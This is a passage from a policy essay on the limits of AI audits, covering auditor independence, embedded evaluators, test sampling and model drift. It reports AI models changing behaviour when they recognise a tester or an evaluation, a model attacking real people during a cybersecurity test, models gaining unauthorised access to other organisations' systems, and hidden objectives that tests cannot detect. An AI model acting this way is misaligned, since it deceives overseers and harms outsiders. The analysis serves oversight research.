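| New York hiring tools | Employers that decide their tool is covered | An exact ratio with no pass mark | Auditors get past selection data, often pooled; applicants get a summary | A city department that has relied on complaints |
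| EU platforms | Platforms that the Commission designates | Legal duties with no agreed way to measure them | Auditors can inspect code and interview staff; the public gets an edited report | The Commission |
| DNA software | Laboratories that want to use it in real cases | Duties to "address" and "consider" | Laboratories can run the software; few publish their audits | Judges, who can exclude the evidence |
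| Training data | Developers of generative AI | A "high-level" or "sufficiently detailed" summary | The public gets the summary; no auditor checks it | The Commission in the EU; in California, the law faces an appeal |

Fixing one of these weak points can expose the next. If New York made every employer register its hiring software, researchers could then calculate how many employers were breaking the law. But Employer A could still register, hand over its data and publish a pooled ratio of 1.00. If the city then banned pooling, the employer would have to publish 0.60, which the law allows. An applicant could use that figure only if she found it and then persuaded a court or another agency to act.

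The Illinois law avoids the first of these problems because its thresholds don't depend on how customers use a model, so Halden couldn't escape an audit by saying that its customers also rely on human judgement. But the auditor would measure Halden against Halden's own framework. When a company writes in such a document that it will "consider" a risk, the auditor may have to conclude very little, as the DNA laboratories' reports show.

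## Can auditors be independent of the companies they examine?

Illinois will let each frontier developer choose and pay its own auditor, as the EU already lets online platforms do. A developer can then choose an auditor because its past reports were gentle. The developer can negotiate what the audit will cover, unless the law fixes the questions, and can influence which documents and staff the auditor sees. A year later, it can hire a different auditor without giving a reason. Even if the developer makes no threats, the auditor's partners know that a harsh report could lose them the contract, and that other developers may read it before choosing their own auditors.

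*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, collects studies that found similar pressures in many other fields. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend not to return to a station that failed them, so lenient stations get more business. Stations with more services to sell to drivers were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded emissions limits. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives at companies that also bought other services from them. But at least one study, of experts who report to the targets of takeovers, found that the chance to sell the targets other services didn't lower the quality of the reports.

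Familiarity with a company, like money, seems to affect an auditor's independence. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. Credit-rating teams were also less accurate when they dealt directly with the company they were rating. Even a determined auditor can miss problems if the company controls access to information and staff. One researcher found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had overlooked several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews beforehand.

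### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or company look more trustworthy than the audit shows it to be. Companies are more tempted to do this when having an audit brings greater rewards. Goodman and Trehu point out that an audit can be a condition for legal immunity, and that large consulting firms such as KPMG and Deloitte already market algorithmic audits.

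HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, is the usual example. It hired the consulting company ORCAA to audit its software. According to Raji and colleagues, HireVue controlled the scope of the audit, announced the results through its own public relations channels and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Critics also complained that HireVue concentrated on fairness and drew attention away from harder questions, such as whether its assessments identify good employees.

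Even if an audit is accurate, a company can describe it misleadingly to people who can't easily read it. If a vendor sells ten assessments and an auditor examines one and finds no bias, the vendor can truthfully advertise that "independent auditors found no bias". Most employers will assume that the auditors examined the assessment they are about to buy.

Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped decide what questions its auditors would ask in what they called a "cooperative audit". Without hiring an auditor, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, boasted of perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. This claim did not address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces.

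### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about what happens when a company no longer chooses and pays its auditor comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

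Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that, according to auditors and plants, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

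The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in two industrial regions, randomly placing 233 under the new system and leaving the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
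| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A second team repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the experiment, the second team also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and wouldn't attract the regulator's attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

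Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, which brings the 29% down to about 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come simply from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This makes sense because the regulator could fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity, and it saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. Better audits might have changed much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

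The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They suspect that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. With checks alone, auditors who wanted more work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The new system also didn't get more plants to submit reports. Around 30% of plants in each group failed to submit one in the first year, and about the same proportion did in the second. Better auditors don't help when companies never submit an audit, which was New York City's main problem with hiring software.

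### A second reading for AI

Auditors in Gujarat's old system filed false reports despite several safeguards. This is a bad sign for the Illinois law, which also relies on safeguards, such as its ban on fees that depend on the result. The ban doesn't do much if an auditor knows that the company will stop hiring it after a bad report.

The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment and procedures, usually within a couple of weeks. If the auditor's reading was far lower than the second team's, it was probably wrong. Parts of an AI audit can be checked this way. A second team could repeat Halden's 1,000 hacking requests on the same version of the model, or check whether the computing logs match the auditor's account of them.

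Other parts of the Gujarat scheme don't carry over to AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of this, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. Two honest auditors could therefore examine Halden's model and disagree. A crude copy of the Gujarat bonus would pay them more when they agree, which might only encourage each to guess what the other will say.

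AI also has far fewer companies and auditors. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a busy team that lost one client lost about a fifteenth of its work. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third. Qualified people are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes him as saying that a role without a counterpart "can't be audited". Many of the people qualified to join such a team will have worked for a developer, or will want to.

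### Enron and the financial auditors

Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting, where companies have hired and paid their auditors for generations and investors still find the results useful. The best-known failure of that system was at Enron, an American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron, and Raji and colleagues say that many people partly blame the failure on Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client.

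Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, approved Enron's accounts and collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out. Its reputation was worth far more than one client's fees, which in theory should have kept it honest. But reputation disciplines auditors slowly, because they can benefit from leniency for years before anyone discovers the problem.

Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and required audit firms to regularly rotate the partner in charge of an audit. Independent directors, not the chief executive, must now hire the auditor.

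But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued that companies should have to change auditing firms periodically, but Congress didn't require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Supervision seems to help. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't, although most of the second group audited foreign companies and may have differed in other ways. The evidence on changing the lead partner is mixed. Companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, perhaps because someone new noticed the errors. But a new partner also has to learn how the company works, and an auditor who has just spent six months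 learning how Halden trains its models may be most useful when the rules require her to leave.

The comparison with accounting therefore suggests that an auditor paid by the client can do useful work if there are detailed accounting rules, a supervisor that inspects the auditor's work and a real prospect of losing the right to practise. AI auditors don't yet have comparable rules or a comparable supervisor. Letting AI developers hire and pay their auditors without these safeguards would copy the part of the accounting system that worked worst.

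### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models and that outsiders should verify this. He proposed that each frontier company give a team of "embedded evaluators" continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei said that Anthropic would do this at once, without waiting for its competitors, and that he wanted governments to require it of other companies.

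According to Krywko, the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He thinks auditors need to talk to people above all, because they can get as little done with a million documents as with none. But he also worries about auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks on Fridays, because the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, described the arrangement as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". I think both worries are reasonable, but addressing one can make the other worse. Regular lunches with the engineers may help an auditor learn that they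 have stopped trusting a safety test, but may also make the auditor reluctant to report it.

The other objection was to redactions. Chiodo said a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei named as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.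 METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, although doing so doesn't make them weaker.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A critical report would be particularly expensive for a company in that position.

### What happened next

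Six days after the essay, Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

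Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from government. Neither source of funding existed yet. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a big customer, it has good reasons to want to know about the product's faults, but it also helps other businesses adopt AI, and a report that frightened them away from Claude could hurt its own sales.

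In October, six METR employees began working at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they could publish their conclusions and that Anthropic had no veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It also says that Anthropic was working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

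METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

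METR had also criticised Anthropic before working inside the company, writing in a review that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). So working inside Anthropic hasn't obviously made METR less willing to criticise the company. But about three weeks is a short time to form friendships that might soften its criticism, and readers can't see any criticisms that METR considered and left out.

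The redactions went roughly as Edwards had predicted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding this information helps Anthropic commercially, but it also fits the company's view that the whole industry should slow down for safety, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

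METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR's readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, even if they can't check it. HireVue's audit didn't give its readers comparable information.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The two projects addressed different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But deeper access may well lead to more redactions, because the evidence that reveals the most about how fast a company is improving its models is also what its rivals would most like to read.

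Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time of the November assessment. METR disclosed the job talks separately from the AI Evaluator Forum's independence checklist, which would not have revealed them. Its question covers only whether staff work for the company while they are evaluating it, so the correct answer was "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

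Amodei has since called for a law on frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for such a law, along with requirements for risk assessments and audits. A legal duty to host evaluators could answer part of Gyges's objection, because Anthropic could no longer remove them whenever it liked. Their independence would still depend partly on whether the company or somebody else chose them.

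### What each remedy would remove

These proposals address different kinds of dependence, and most leave others in place.

| Remedy | What the company loses | What could still influence the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | The choice of auditor and the power to drop one | Restricted access; hopes of a job |
| Developers pay into a common fund | Direct control of the fee | The wish to be rehired, if the company still chooses |
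| A licensing body inspects auditors' work | Some of its ability to find a lenient auditor | The choice and the fee, if the company keeps both |
| Limits on other business and on moving between jobs | The ability to offer contracts or jobs as a reward | Friendship and a shared outlook |
| The law fixes the questions and the right of access | Control over what the auditor examines | The fee and the choice |
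| A public agency does the audit | The choice and the fee | Politics, budgets and hopes of a job in industry |

Pooled funding is probably the easiest to arrange, and Anthropic already says it would be better than paying evaluators directly. But pooling achieves little if developers still choose their auditors. If Halden pays $2 million into a fund and the fund pays whichever auditor Halden selects, Marlow still has to please Halden. The pool also has to be compulsory, or a developer could stop paying after a bad year.

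Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from developers, but it needs enough qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. For example, Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. He found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, a strict rule would bar a company partly owned by one developer from assessing that developer's main rival, and there may be only a handful of other qualified auditors.

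Licensing works more like the audit oversight board created after Enron. The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, whereas California's proposed register of auditors would mostly help people report misconduct. A licence gives Marlow something to lose besides Halden's business. But the licensing body has to check Marlow's work itself. Gujarat's regulator could also take away an auditor's certificate, and auditors there still reported false readings.

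A public auditor doesn't need Halden's fees but may still need its cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let a leading British AI safety institute test its latest model at the time, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The European Commission can demand access to a model, so a developer couldn't refuse it in the same way. Public auditors also depend on politicians. Semafor reported that organisations on the left and right were asking the Trump administration to publish its own framework for AI security. An agency that answers to such a government might be independent of Halden but still tell the public very little.

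A law could copy most of the Gujarat system for questions with checkable answers. A public body would assign the auditor, pay from a compulsory fund and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. When honest experts disagree on a question, such as whether a model might one day resist human control, the second team can't tell whether the first team's answer is right. Two auditors chosen by different bodies may be more useful in those cases, if they publish their reasoning separately so that readers can see where they differ.

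## Can an audit establish how a model will behave?

Even an honest auditor with a secure fee sees only a small sample of what a model will do. Suppose Halden fixes the 20 failures in its original test, and the model then refuses all 1,000 new hacking requests that an auditor sends it. The model's true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that rarely fails can easily refuse 1,000 requests in a row.

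Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model fails on a fraction p of such requests and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 1,000 is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, so the model could still help with as many as 3,000 of a million such requests. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

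How much this matters depends on the harm. A limit of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 failures in a million conversations, which would be a nuisance if the chatbot were merely rude. That limit is too high for answers that help someone release a dangerous virus, because even one could cause a catastrophe.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 50 requests and reworded each one 20 times, and the model responds the same way to every version of a request, the audit has only 50 independent tests. The failure rate could then be almost 6%.

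The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask the model. Auditors can't sample future requests, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Even small differences in wording can change the results. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI when asked. Among the text models, the disclosure rate ranged from 8% to 92%. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. An auditor who asks a question the same way a thousand times may therefore get a precise estimate that doesn't apply to most customers.

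### When the model recognises the tester

A test can also differ from real use because of who runs it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The researchers call this "user awareness". Models often have a good clue to the user's identity, because tools such as Claude Code include the user's email address in the model's input.

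The researchers put together 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude the same tasks under each identity, with 100 items per task. Claude had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

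The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary Americans, well-known people in AI made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. Claude also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. It refused borderline requests no less often on average.

Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, suspicion of these requests rose by 14 points. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower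 with Askell in 22 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 16.

An auditor from a well-known safety organisation who logs in under her own name might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. Zhong and colleagues also worry that many safety tests, because they use made-up people and companies, could miss behaviour that appears only with real and important ones.

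These results wouldn't overturn many audits. In three of the four tasks, Claude gave a judgement, such as a grade or an estimate, and the researchers found nothing obviously harmful. But the same version of a model gave different results to different people for no good reason, and nobody knows how large the effect might be on a more dangerous question.

Auditors may also find it hard to tell when this is happening. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of cases, although their behaviour still changed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

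A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators during a test of political flattery, "I think you're testing me". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a newer model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

To correct audit results for a model's awareness of being tested, readers need to know how much that awareness changes its behaviour as well as how often. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without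 one, a reader can't tell whether the test results make the model look better than it is, or by how much.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

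Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware of the test. We can't tell which from the scores alone, because either would produce the same good results.

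### When an audit expires

A correct audit result may soon be out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as a venture capital fund and decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The prompts in each comparison differed only in the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with a total of 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

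By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available there under the same name. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later the gap was about €13,000, and an apparent preference for founders with French names had disappeared.

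Facchini measured nine such effects. Together they changed by more than chance would easily explain, but no single change passed the strictest statistical test. The study therefore shows that the overall pattern changed, but not which preferences did. The records from 2025 don't confirm which model answered, so Facchini relies on the saved code that requested GPT-4.1.

The replacements for retired models could also mislead an auditor who measures only one outcome. DeepSeek's older model gave elite graduates about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded, and its successor gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only these amounts would have reported an improvement, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

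Every model favoured elite graduates when judging the original start-up, in all 16 runs. An audit from 2025 would have been right about the direction of the bias in 2026, but often wrong about its size or form. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, and education isn't a protected characteristic in the way that race and sex are.

Providers decide when to replace or retire a model. Facchini found that six companies promise between zero and six months' notice in their documents before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months but gave three for the models in the study, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or legal reasons. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in its online changelog, but a customer who read only the model's answers would not have known.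 New York City lets employers rely on a hiring audit for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

Facchini proposes three remedies. Auditors should test a provider's successive models as a group, since some biases persist from one to the next. Every response should identify the model version that produced it. A change to the model should trigger a new audit, and providers should have to announce such changes.

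The proposals would help, but version labels can't reveal every change in a model's behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 showed a noticeably stronger preference for elite graduates in October than it had five weeks earlier, although its label was the same. Facchini can't say whether the model had changed or just varies from one run to the next. A provider can also alter filters or default settings without changing the model's weights.

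Repeating audits after every change would also be expensive. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two or three of them. Evaluators' computing costs are rising sharply, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

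### A true proof of a small claim

Readers can check little of what developers publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them using the accompanying information. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports. About 38% of all the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were.

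Cryptography can let outsiders check some claims about a model without revealing trade secrets. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of a model and later prove that a particular answer came from that model, without showing anyone the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes similar proofs that a developer carried out each step of training on specified data, or that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models.

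In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris and colleagues warn that technical verification can create misplaced trust. They trace this to the way researchers turn a governance problem into one that a computer can solve. To do so, researchers have to make simplifying assumptions, which they seldom examine, and this leads to what the paper calls systematic fallacies.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether Halden's model is safe to use with patients. A cryptographer can't prove that, so Halden proves that the model with a certain fingerprint answered 98% of 1,000 medical questions correctly, and advertises its model as "mathematically verified". The proof is sound, but it covers only one step in the argument that the model is safe. The hospital may assume the other steps have been verified too, although nobody has checked that the questions resemble those of its patients, that 98% is good enough,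 or that the wrong answers don't include fatal advice.

Someone also has to decide what the proof will check against. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which computer hardware confirms which model assessed a grant application by comparing the model with a reference record. The paper warns of a conflict of interest if the agency that uses the model also maintains the record. Even if the hardware works perfectly, the agency could list the wrong model as the approved one.

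*Position* (2026), which calls for technical standards for AI governance, offers a good defence of verification. It concedes that bad information can still enter the system, but argues that verification makes deception harder and makes false claims "provable rather than merely disputable". For example, a fingerprint would have removed Facchini's doubt about which model answered in 2025. It would also expose Halden if the company had an auditor test one model and then gave customers a cheaper one. These uses are valuable as long as people don't assume that a model is safe because its identity has been verified.

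### Looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. Seth and Sankarapu, who work for the AI company Lexsi Labs, argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that this is especially true when checking that a model has no hidden objectives. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability or put bounds on how biased it is, but they can't rule out hidden objectives, because a model that concealed them throughout the tests would leave the same record as one that never had them. Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to get access to a model's internal activity as well.

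Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple detectors, trained on models' internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, such a detector would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. An auditor could still use it to choose which answers to read closely, but not to certify that a model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu themselves think that methods for understanding a model's internal workings aren't yet mature enough to fill the gap.

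Even with complete access, developers remain uncertain about how their models will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from the company's models is low but lists several limits to that argument, including that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Outsiders have sometimes had far less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the report's section on this risk using only the report itself.

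### Watching models in use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Samples of real conversations would avoid many of the problems with artificial tests. They would also show whether the model's behaviour had changed since the last audit.

Steinhardt was less convinced, because a random sample doesn't reveal new problems before they happen, and finding a failure in the records afterwards is too late if even one would be a disaster. And if a model fails once in a million conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them has only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure.

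Automated monitors can read far more than people can, and some can stop an action before it does harm. But UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many of these techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well. The institute has also warned that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

A company can easily miss incidents in its own records, as Anthropic did in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic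 noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious. This is reassuring, though the search relied on one of Anthropic's own models to recognise misconduct by others. Anthropic found the fourth incident partly because it was preparing the records for METR, an outside evaluator.

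### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can also examine how a company makes decisions, which usually changes more slowly than its models. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels at which a developer's internal auditors could work. Outside auditors could examine the same things if they had enough access.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date |
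| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals and filters | Fast, as models and methods of attack change |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or stop a release | Slowest |

If an auditor finds that Halden's sales director can override the safety team without giving a reason, that finding will probably still matter after Halden has replaced its model twice. An auditor who checks how Halden isolates its tests from the internet might prevent accidents with future models. According to Gomez and colleagues, these audits are also cheaper because they rely less on scarce AI specialists.

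But a careful company can still build a dangerous model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for examining both the process and its results. Assessors interview everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects, and study the data, models and test results. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the method. They considered the early findings encouraging but didn't try to show that a better process causes better results, which would need long studies in several fields.

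The DNA laboratories followed a recognised standard without establishing when their software would fail, and an audit of procedure alone would have passed them. That is a good reason to examine both the process and the model. Testing the model can reveal that a well-designed process has produced a bad result, but auditors may need to examine the process to find out that the company ignored the test.

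### Claims an audit can support today

The answer depends on what the auditor is asked to confirm.

| Claim | Can an audit support it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can help with a particular attack | Yes | One well-documented success is enough |
| This version fails on fewer than 0.3% of requests like these | Yes, for the day of the test | 1,000 independent tests without a failure are enough |
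| The company ran the tests it reported and followed its release rule | Yes, with records and interviews | The auditor can compare the logs with the published account |
| The model can't help with a particular attack | Only weakly | Testers with more skill or time might succeed |
| Customers will see the same behaviour next year | No | The provider may change or replace the model |
| The model has no hidden objectives | No | A model that hid them could pass the same tests |

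A careful auditor could write that on 3 March a named version of Halden's model, with its usual filters, refused all 1,000 requests drawn from a stated source. The auditor could then conclude that the model's failure rate on similar requests was probably below 0.3%. The auditor would also state which accounts the testers used, what internal evidence they saw, and that the result no longer applies once Halden changes the model, its filters or its default settings.

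An auditor who called Halden's model "independently verified as safe", as its marketing department would probably prefer, would be giving an opinion about future users, future versions and possibly hidden objectives, which the 1,000 tests didn't measure. If Halden wants to release a model whose hidden objectives could be catastrophic, the auditor can check the controls meant to limit the damage, but can't certify that they will never be needed.

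## Does attention to models crowd out attention to power?

An audit that can confirm only narrow claims would not be worth winning if campaigners had to give up an antitrust case or a tax on the companies' investors to get it. Vertesi and colleagues do not measure what campaigners give up. Other sources offer some evidence, but more of it concerns what companies want than what campaigners gave up.

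### What displacement would look like

If audit laws crowd out structural remedies, we would expect governments that pass them to later do less about market power, tax and ownership than similar governments that don't. We would also expect companies to support audits while fighting structural remedies, and funders to shift research and campaign money, as when a foundation that used to fund work on cloud monopolies funds benchmarks instead.

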